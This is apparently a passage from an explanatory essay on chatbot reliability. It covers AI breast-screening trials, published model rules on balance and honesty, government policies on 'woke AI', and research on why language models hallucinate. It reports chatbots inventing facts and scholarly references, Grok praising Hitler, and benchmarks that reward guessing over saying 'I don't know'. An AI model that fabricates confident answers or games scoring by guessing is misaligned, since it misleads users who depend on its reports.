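The complaint about hidden sources has held up best. When Astra answers a physics question with a formula it has memorised, the user doesn't automatically learn which paper the formula came from. Search partly addresses this by letting a chatbot link to its sources, but the user still doesn't see the pages the chatbot passed over. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* describes teachers who accept the risks of bias and hallucination and train students to question what chatbots write. This approach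 is sensible in a classroom, but it leaves the checking to the user.

Marcus wrote in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, three years after ChatGPT's launch, that the underlying technology was unreliable and always had been. Arguments about what a model is can't settle whether it is reliable. A calculator has no concern for truth either, and people rely on it because it passes tests.

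### How researchers tested a tool with one job

A Swedish trial of breast screening, called MASAI, shows what a thorough test looks like. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial compared this with a routine that used an AI program. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one routine or the other between April 2021 and December 2022. Under the AI routine, the program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

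After the first 80,033 women, the researchers checked that radiologists using AI weren't finding fewer cancers. In the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and those using AI had 44% less reading to do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the early and later results.

A program might find more cancers by picking up many harmless ones, yet miss the dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which come to light between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but screening with AI met the trial's standard for being no worse. It detected 80.5% of cancers,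 against 73.8% without AI, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Gommers and colleagues concluded that health services could consider adopting AI-supported screening.

The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* adds that the radiologists were fairly experienced and that nobody recorded the women's race or ethnicity. The trial therefore can't show whether the tool works equally well for every ethnic group, so bias remains a question even for a tool with only one task.

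Results from ordinary clinics are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a German study of 463,094 women in which the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while the share of women called back hardly changed.

Researchers can also retest the program when its maker updates it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version from the Swedish trial with a newer one on the same old mammograms, whose outcomes were already known. Of the cancers that screening had found, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were nearly equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

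A tool with a single job can be given such tests, but that doesn't mean anyone has run them or that the tool will pass. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use when researchers tested it independently. It scored 0.63 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

### Whether a general chatbot could face the same test

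Researchers can run a trial like MASAI on a general chatbot if they pick one task for it. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It is now an old model, and this was a single trial with no real patients. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a chatbot's usefulness by its own test scores, since access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores even though it scored much higher alone.

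Chatbots are hard to test on everything because they answer so many kinds of question. If a chatbot's true error rate on one kind were 1 in 1,000, the chance of it getting *n* independent answers right in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3,000. To show that the error rate is lower than that, a developer therefore needs some 3,000 correct answers in a row, and experts to grade them, for each kind of question. A random sample of 3,000 questions from everything users ask would take much less work and give a fair average, but it might include none about taxes in Malawi.

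Results also don't transfer easily from one use to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI with two other studies, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists or assisted a single one. The review advises against using the combined figure because the studies addressed different questions, even though all three concerned the same kind of X-ray. Drug interactions and employment law have much less in common, so a chatbot's record on one is a far poorer guide to its record on the other.

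Time is another problem. MASAI took nearly five years from the first woman's enrolment to the final results, and ChatGPT didn't exist when it began. Developers could give each new model the same fixed set of questions, much as researchers did with the old mammograms. But to test for bias, they would have to decide in advance what to look for. Bender and colleagues point out that most audits start from categories in American law, such as race and gender, and may miss the groups that matter elsewhere.

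Radiologists who screen for breast cancer can eventually discover their mistakes, because a cancer they missed may appear a year later. No such event will settle whether a tax cut was good. Testers can compare a chatbot's answers to such questions with the available evidence, or with its answers to people on the other side, but somebody has to write down what a good answer must contain before they can grade the answers.

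## The case for chatbots bound by rules on evidence and balance

Some developers have begun to write rules for what a good answer must contain. Supporters of these rules take a position between the enthusiasts and the critics. They accept that no model knows everything or is free of a viewpoint, but they think people can still depend on a chatbot if it admits when it doesn't know, shows its sources, separates fact from opinion and treats opposing sides alike.

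A chatbot that followed these rules might answer a question about the tax cut in Malawi by saying that it found two news reports on the law and no study of its effects. It would link to both reports and warn that American findings may not apply. The user would learn how little evidence there is, though not whether the tax cut worked.

### Encyclopedias, broadcasters and courts

People already rely on institutions whose staff have opinions. Wikipedia requires its editors, whatever their own opinions, to describe the significant views in reliable published sources, in proportion to each view's prominence there. British broadcasters must show "due impartiality", where "due" means appropriate to the subject, so a programme on vaccines needn't give half its time to someone who thinks they don't work. Courts hear both sides, apply a standard of proof that the law sets in advance, and usually give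 reasons.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, sets out how Anthropic wants its chatbot to behave and makes a similar comparison. It says it can be healthy to depend on an AI as one depends on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, without checking every claim, as long as the source is reliable and people would trust it less if it stopped being so.

That condition is harder for a chatbot to meet, because much of these institutions' reliability comes from people who can object. In a trial, the other side's lawyer can object, and the loser can often appeal. Anyone can read a Wikipedia article's editing history and dispute a sentence. In 2018 the British regulator Ofcom ruled against the BBC because a radio interviewer hadn't sufficiently challenged a former chancellor's claims about the climate. A chatbot writes for one person at a time, so if its answer about a tax cut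 leaves out the deficit, no opponent of the tax cut is there to complain.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, sets different rules for factual and moral questions. A model asked a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, should use reliable sources and emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. It should answer a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for "fundamental human rights violations", so a model asked about legalising slavery should answer that slavery is wrong.

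When a topic has several sides, OpenAI says the model should give the best arguments for each and divide its attention according to how widely people accept a view and how much evidence supports it. Those two measures can conflict. Suppose half of voters believe that a tax cut paid for itself, but hardly any economists do. The claim would deserve a lot of space based on its acceptance among voters but very little based on the evidence. OpenAI doesn't specify in that guideline whose acceptance counts.

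The rules also cover answers that are true but lopsided. Both companies forbid misleading or steering people by "selective emphasis", which would rule out a reply that mentions only the new jobs after a tax cut. OpenAI counts refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a kind of agenda, whereas John Herrman predicted that chatbots would grow more cautious. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model asked about Tiananmen Square breaks the rules if it changes the subject or describes the square's history without mentioning the massacre of 1989.

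OpenAI's ranking of outcomes runs from a confident right answer, the best, through a hedged right answer, no answer and a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong answer, the worst. How confident a model must be before it answers also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. If the two are equal, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. If the harm is nine times the good, the threshold is 90%. OpenAI leaves the threshold to the model's judgment, with the rule of thumb that the model should express doubt whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does.

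OpenAI keeps revising the text. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their limits. The guidance on premises matters a good deal for politics, where people often ask why a law had an effect it may not have had.

Askell and colleagues rely more on judgment and less on rules. They want Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. They call giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and consider it a breach of honesty. On politics, however, they want Claude to generally avoid volunteering its opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. They also want it to use neutral terms and try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical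 or moral consensus". One of their reasons is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging each of them slightly could affect a whole society.

Those who prefer judgment to rules do so because a rule can produce a bad result in a case that nobody foresaw. They also admit that judgment is harder to predict and evaluate, which is a real drawback for anyone who hopes rules will make chatbots dependable. A tester can check whether an answer links to its sources much more easily than whether it was wise.

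Both companies also let businesses that build on their models change many of these defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved answer begins with "No", and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI is stricter about its own app, and promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. That promise doesn't cover a shop's or newspaper's chatbot, even if it uses the same model.

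### One tax question, three approaches

Another worked example in the Model Spec is the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" The approved answer has one paragraph on revenue for public services and fairness, then another on lost investment, slower growth and rich people moving their money abroad. It ends by describing the choice as a balance between revenue, economic impact and values.

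Few people would call this answer biased, but it isn't very informative. It has no figures or sources, and a reader can't tell how large or common capital flight is, so it does little to meet OpenAI's own standard of giving views attention in proportion to the evidence. The wording is also slightly uneven, since higher taxes "can generate significant revenue" but only "may" have unintended consequences.

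Under Anthropic's rules, Claude would probably also present both sides and give no verdict. But the rules also require calibration and forbid vagueness, which should lead Claude to explain which of these effects economists have measured and how far they agree. If the user then asked for Claude's opinion, it could honestly decline to give one, but it would be dishonest to present the evidence as more evenly divided than it is.

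xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes its aim differently. Musk has called for a "maximum truth-seeking" AI, and in July 2025 xAI published instructions telling its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. A chatbot built in that spirit should be readier to give a verdict, for example that a particular tax rise brought in much less money than its supporters had promised. This is an advantage where the evidence is one-sided and other chatbots hedge out of caution. It doesn't help with the word "should", which depends partly on values. A chatbot that aims only at truth would have to leave that part unanswered, or else present a preference as a finding.

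### What governments ask for

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that allows US government agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

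The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's output, with a large exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. A company can therefore comply partly by disclosing, for instance, its system prompt, specifications or test results. The order also does not apply to chatbots for the general public.

Among its reasons, the 2025 US executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, and another that objected to misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Model Spec includes almost the same question, and the only answer it marks as compliant is "Yes", meaning that misgendering would be acceptable.

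In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The guidance gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to put the principles into their purchasing rules and set up a way for staff to report answers that violate them. Under the order, a supplier that breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem must pay for removing the model. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, describes the guidance as "relatively limited". The guidance bans no particular model and mainly requires suppliers to explain how they built, trained and modified theirs. It exempts military national security systems, models under free open-source licences, and models that contractors use only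 incidentally.

Agencies have been slow to finish their mandatory procedures. The Department of Energy set out its own in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* on May 8, 2026, about two months after the deadline. The OMB guidance expires in December 2027 unless the OMB director decides otherwise.

So an order against "woke AI" has largely become a set of disclosure requirements. In Lawfare, a publication on law and security, Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves and scrutinizes existing contracts only weakly. Reports from staff provide some check, but an employee sees one answer at a time, and a slight bias may only show across hundreds.

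The European Union asks developers to describe a model's principles and gives them more freedom to choose those principles. Under its voluntary Code of Practice, developers of the most powerful models agree to specify which principles a model should follow, how it ranks them and which topics it should refuse, and to supply its system prompt. *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. This commitment allows xAI to put truth first and OpenAI to put balance first. China's 2023 rules for generative AI are far more prescriptive. They call for content that is accurate and that upholds "core socialist values". Since Chinese censors suppress discussion of the Tiananmen Square massacre, a chatbot there can't give the answer that OpenAI's rules require.

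### Who decides what counts as balanced

Whoever writes the rules on balance also decides what counts as balance, and China is an extreme case of this problem. The American order has the same weakness in a milder form. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI, and classes DEI as an ideology. Yet psychologists run experiments on whether unconscious bias affects behaviour, and they disagree about the results. A model that followed the truth-seeking principle would report that evidence, whatever it showed, but an official who read the neutrality principle strictly could count the answer as a violation.

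Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from "ideological dogmas" would mean in practice. Trump's own remarks don't suggest neutrality. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him telling the audience at the signing that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A defender of the order can fairly reply that it targets manipulated answers, not discussion of particular ideas, and that it directs OMB to give suppliers latitude. But a company that wants federal contracts still has an obvious reason to keep its models well away from the ideas the order lists.

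Companies face the same objection, and nobody elected them. Hardly anyone minds that OpenAI wants its models to condemn slavery, but OpenAI also decides which other questions are clear enough for a straight answer. Askell and colleagues concede that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". They aim for value judgments that a wide range of people could feel reasonably comfortable with. The essay *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* accepts that Anthropic will need to amend the document, but objects that the company doesn't address who must approve the changes.

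OpenAI replies that somebody has to choose how to trade one value against another. A more intelligent model wouldn't remove that need, because intelligence doesn't determine the right trade-off, and a model with no written rules would make the choice itself. Published rules also let outsiders tell a mistake from a policy. If ChatGPT refuses to criticise OpenAI, for example, anyone can look up the rule and see that it should have complied. The company adds that any employee can propose changes to the rules and that dozens have written parts of them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes how the company also used feedback on the first version.

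This is a good argument for writing the rules down and publishing them, but a much weaker one for letting the company have the last word. A Wikipedia reader who thinks an article is slanted can edit it and argue with the other editors in public, while a ChatGPT user can only send feedback and hope the company acts on it.

### Whether models follow the rules

A published rule may also fail to change what a model does. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and gives reasons why its models miss it. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. If it learns from many political examples that a good answer lists two sides, it might also list two sides when a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, even though the evidence indicates that they don't. Askell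 and colleagues likewise warn that Claude may fall short of Anthropic's ideals.

Even when a model follows an instruction, the result can be far from what the instruction's author wanted. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed outdated instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

The best argument for written rules is that without them, nobody can show that a model broke one. OpenAI has released a small set of test scenarios that aims to cover as much of its Model Spec as possible. Its newer models comply more often than its older ones, though the company notes that judging the older models by more recent rules put them at a small disadvantage. Anthropic's *Political even-handedness* describes a test of how evenly models treat political requests, which other developers can also run.

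Some of the rules are much easier to test than others. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model grades the same mathematical proof twice, once under the name Mike and once under the name Maria, and must give both the same score. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can run this test in a minute. It is harder to test whether an answer about a tax cut gives each view the attention the evidence deserves, because economists may still be arguing about the evidence.

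## Whether gaps in training data make errors unavoidable

OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to admit when they don't know something, but chatbots often make up an answer instead. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three got it wrong. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude described an investment fund.

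*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), argues that pretraining leads a model to write false statements even if all its training text is true, and that the tests developers rely on then reward it for guessing. They prove the first claim mathematically, while the second is mainly an argument about incentives. They posted an earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in September 2025.

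### From judging statements to writing them

The proof compares writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Judging is usually easier, since someone who can't name the capital of Burkina Faso may still know that it isn't Paris. Any language model can be used as a judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Statements with a probability above some threshold count as true, and the rest count as false. Kalai and colleagues show that if this judge makes many mistakes, the model will also write many false statements.

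They assume that the training text contains no errors, so that bad data can't be the cause. Call the set of plausible true statements V and the set of plausible false ones E. The threshold is 1/|E|, the probability each false statement would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over the false ones. The test for the judge is a mixture. Half of it consists of true statements, as common in the mixture as in real text, and half of false statements picked at random. Then:

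error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong. |V|/|E| is the number of true statements divided by the number of false ones. For a birthday, this ratio is only 1/364, since one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

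The factor of 2 arises because the two halves of the mixture are weighted equally. When the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, but its weight in the mixture is only half of 1/|E|. The statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misjudgement rate. The judge can also reject true statements that are common in real text, which means the model gives them too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the missing probability can't go to statements the judge accepted, so nearly all of it goes to false statements the judge rejected.

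Suppose a model has no information about the birthdays of 1,000 people. Of the 365,000 possible statements about who was born on which date, 1,000 are true. The model gives each statement a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the judge rejects them all and is wrong about the true half of the mixture. The misjudgement rate is 0.5 and δ is zero, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

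Spelling is at the other extreme. It follows patterns that a model can learn, so the judge rarely makes mistakes and the formula allows an error rate near zero.

Pretraining tends to keep the calibration error δ small. Calibration here concerns how often a model *writes* things, not how confident it sounds. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p over the training text, and if a model wrote its accepted statements too rarely, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower that average.

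### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala, had already estimated how many facts a model will lack. They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One of their examples is that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write such sentences all the time, so a model that predicts text well has to treat them as likely, but nearly all the ones it made up would be false.

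Nobody can count the facts missing from a dataset, but the facts that appear exactly once can be used to estimate how much is missing. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species.

Birthdays work the same way. Suppose that 20% of the birthday mentions in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of new mentions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If a base model answers questions about these people, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right about each, so it should be wrong on at least about a fifth of birthday questions. The people it gets wrong needn't be those whose birthdays appeared once, since it may have memorised those.

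Kalai and colleagues extended this result to models that answer questions, and to training data that include some replies of "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than:

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.2, 364 wrong dates per question, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 18%. A calibrated model could provably have an error rate of about 20% in this case, so the gaps alone don't force the rate much higher.

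Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction in simulations where they controlled how many facts appeared once. The rate of false statements started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line with the share of such facts. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to some training examples. Doing this for about 6% of the examples halved the rate of false statements in some cases, which is consistent with the formula, in which a larger δ lowers the minimum.

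Collecting more text doesn't necessarily help. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the fraction of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define "innovation" as the probability that a model writes a statement that isn't in its training data. In their setting, a model can't hallucinate without innovating, and a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, no matter how much data it has.

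This depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for physics, where GPT-6 Astra calculated true answers that nobody had published. A question about a tax cut usually involves both kinds of fact. A model can't work out the date when Malawi's law took effect if it hasn't seen it, because the date is arbitrary, but it can calculate how much a two-point cut saves someone on a given income.

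### Why tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers can train a model to reply "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. They reviewed ten influential tests in subjects including science, mathematics and programming. Nine give essentially no credit for saying "I don't know", and the tenth may score that reply below an answer with factual errors.

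Suppose a model has 60% confidence in an answer. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns none. The model should guess even at 1% confidence. Now suppose the test also deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so guessing earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and the model should abstain. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints this penalty as 2.) In general, guessing beats abstaining exactly when the model's confidence is greater than t.

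The choice of scoring can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy, but if each error loses a point, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When the researchers told both models that errors would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, so it had previously abstained on some questions it could get right.

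Kalai and colleagues want standard tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. They tried this on four leading models of late 2025. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy (GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, a version of the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. But the models were still overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

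The experiment shows what the tests reward, but not how much they contribute to the errors of today's chatbots. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI while contributing to the study, and it is convenient for any one company to blame tests that the whole industry uses. Developers can also reward a chatbot for not answering in their own training, whatever the public tests do. OpenAI's published rules already rank a wrong answer below no answer.

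The scheme suits short questions better than long ones. If an explanation of a tax law contains thirty independent claims, each 99% likely to be right, there is a 26% chance that at least one is false. Leaving out the least certain claims would usually be better than refusing to explain the law. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting answers into right, wrong and withheld is a deliberate simplification, and that users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be.

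### How well models recall rare facts

Models also get many facts wrong that appear several times in their training data. They are notorious for inventing scholarly references, for example. A published paper is usually listed on its authors' web pages, in indexes and in other papers' bibliographies, so the argument about facts seen once does not explain these errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may have too little capacity to store so many details.

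In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that models answered a question correctly more often when more training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports the same pattern for a small model called nanochat, which was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than fifty training documents as when it appeared in one to five. Accuracy also generally rose with the answer's frequency in the training data when nanochat had outside evidence to read.

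Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of frequency and model size together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They used software to check whether the references existed and another model to judge their relevance. Among the 16 models of known size, a curve based only on model size and the number of published works on the topic explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. A tenfold increase in size moved a model about three times as far along the curve as a tenfold increase in published works.

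The small models failed in crude ways. One listed nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book with different dates. Larger models could recall papers that were less famous, but they still did better on some topics than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The team estimated that a model would need to be about 30 times larger to score 0.90 on the second topic.

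The study has some weaknesses. Smith and colleagues couldn't see the models' training data, so they used the number of published works as a stand-in. One of them also co-founded the company whose software checked the references, although the others did the comparison with human judgments.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Google researchers Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about whether models fail to store rare facts or fail to use them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where Oasis played its first show (the Boardwalk club). To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it supply the missing detail. To check whether it could use the fact, they asked about it directly, in different wordings and in both directions (where did Oasis first play, and which band first played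 at the Boardwalk?).

The best models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Reasoning before answering helped most with the obscure facts. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall without it.

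A wrong answer about something rare doesn't prove that the training data lacked it. But Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that facts on Wikipedia are fairly prominent. A Malawian tax law covered by two news reports is more like the topic with 32 published works. More reasoning is unlikely to recover a date that was never in the data.

Some errors have little to do with missing facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The researchers also gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists except for one fact, which ruled out one of them. Models often chose the wrong scientist even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts, so more training text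 about either scientist might not have helped.

Developers can check whether a model's errors come from gaps in its training data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a model report, describes how the developers found web pages relevant to their test questions and checked whether the training data included them. In trial runs, adding the pages raised scores. The developers don't expect to fill every gap, and they intend the model to search for rare and recent facts.

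### Facts near and after the knowledge cutoff

The estimate based on facts seen once assumes that people ask about topics in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Questions about events after the knowledge cutoff break that assumption, so a model without search can do much worse on them than the estimate suggests. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, correctly judged 70% of claims from before 2024 and 49% of claims newer than its training data.

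Training data also contains less about the months just before the cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years, so a training set covers recent events less fully than a later collection would, as *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) explains. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined millions of facts drawn from GPT-4.1, which has a stated cutoff of June 1, 2024. Of 232 deaths that the model dated to 2024, fewer than 20 fell in June or later. A model asked for its cutoff may give too early a date, and it may also invent events from long after its training ended, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025).

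A model can also have learned about a change and still give the old answer. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its provinces from 63 to 34. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province certain old addresses now belong to. At least 20 had learned about the reform, in that they named the right new province at least half the time when the question mentioned it. But when the question gave no hint of a date, 14 of those 20 named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers.

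Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised some models to 100%. Stating today's date in the system prompt, where developers normally put it, worked less well. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone.

This is probably because decades of text use the old map and only about a year of text uses the new one. For the same reason, a model that can describe the tax cut in detail could still give the earlier rate to someone who asks for the top rate of income tax without mentioning a date. The models' knowledge of the Vietnamese reform was also shallow. Phan and Nguyen found several models that knew the new province for 68% to 84% of the affected wards but knew the new ward for at most 4% of the wards whose names had changed.

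### Models that abstain or look things up

The proof applies to base models that answer whether or not they know. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates, provided its database is right. It uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Because it writes "I don't know" far more often than people do, it is badly calibrated in the proof's sense. This makes δ large, so the formula no longer implies that the system must make errors.

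Post-training can move a chatbot part of the way towards such a system. GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala treat this as a trade-off for fewer false statements. They warn against reading their result as showing that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that recognising its limits may be easier for a small model. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

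Search also helps by supplying facts that the model never learned. But when a search finds no answer, a model trained to guess may still guess.

A chatbot that only answered from a fixed list would not be very useful. But according to theoretical work cited by Kalai and colleagues, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or leave out some valid ones. Developers therefore have to choose how often a chatbot should decline to answer. Without search, an honest chatbot would often have to decline questions about little-documented places.

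### The claim that every model must err

Other researchers have claimed that no computer program can avoid hallucination, whatever its training. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024) gives the best-known proof, using diagonalization, a technique Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Suppose all the models are in one numbered list and all possible questions are in another. We can make up a set of correct answers in which the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If we return to each model again and again as we go down the list of questions, we can make every model wrong about infinitely many. A larger model or better data doesn't help, because the improved model is also somewhere on the list.

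This doesn't contradict the example of the database and calculator. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid reply, while the diagonal argument counts every reply except the chosen answer as an error, including "I don't know". The "facts" in the diagonal argument are also artificial, since they are chosen only to differ from the models' answers. The proof gives no reason to think that real facts, such as birthdays or tax rates, follow that pattern.

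The proof also doesn't show how often a model will err. A model that was wrong only on questions number 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make infinitely many errors, but just six in the first million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which there is one set of correct answers that every model gets wrong infinitely often, but formally argues that the errors can still be rare enough to ignore. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes too far when it concludes from a similar proof that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", since an infinite number of errors can still be a tiny share of all answers.

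Kalai and colleagues' result is more useful in practice than the diagonal argument, because it identifies the questions a base model will answer badly and suggests remedies, such as more documents on a neglected subject, search, and training that rewards abstention. The diagonal argument rules out a guarantee that a chatbot will answer every conceivable question correctly. A developer can still promise fewer than one error per thousand on a particular kind of question, and test that promise with a few thousand real questions of that kind.

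## How accuracy differs from subject to subject

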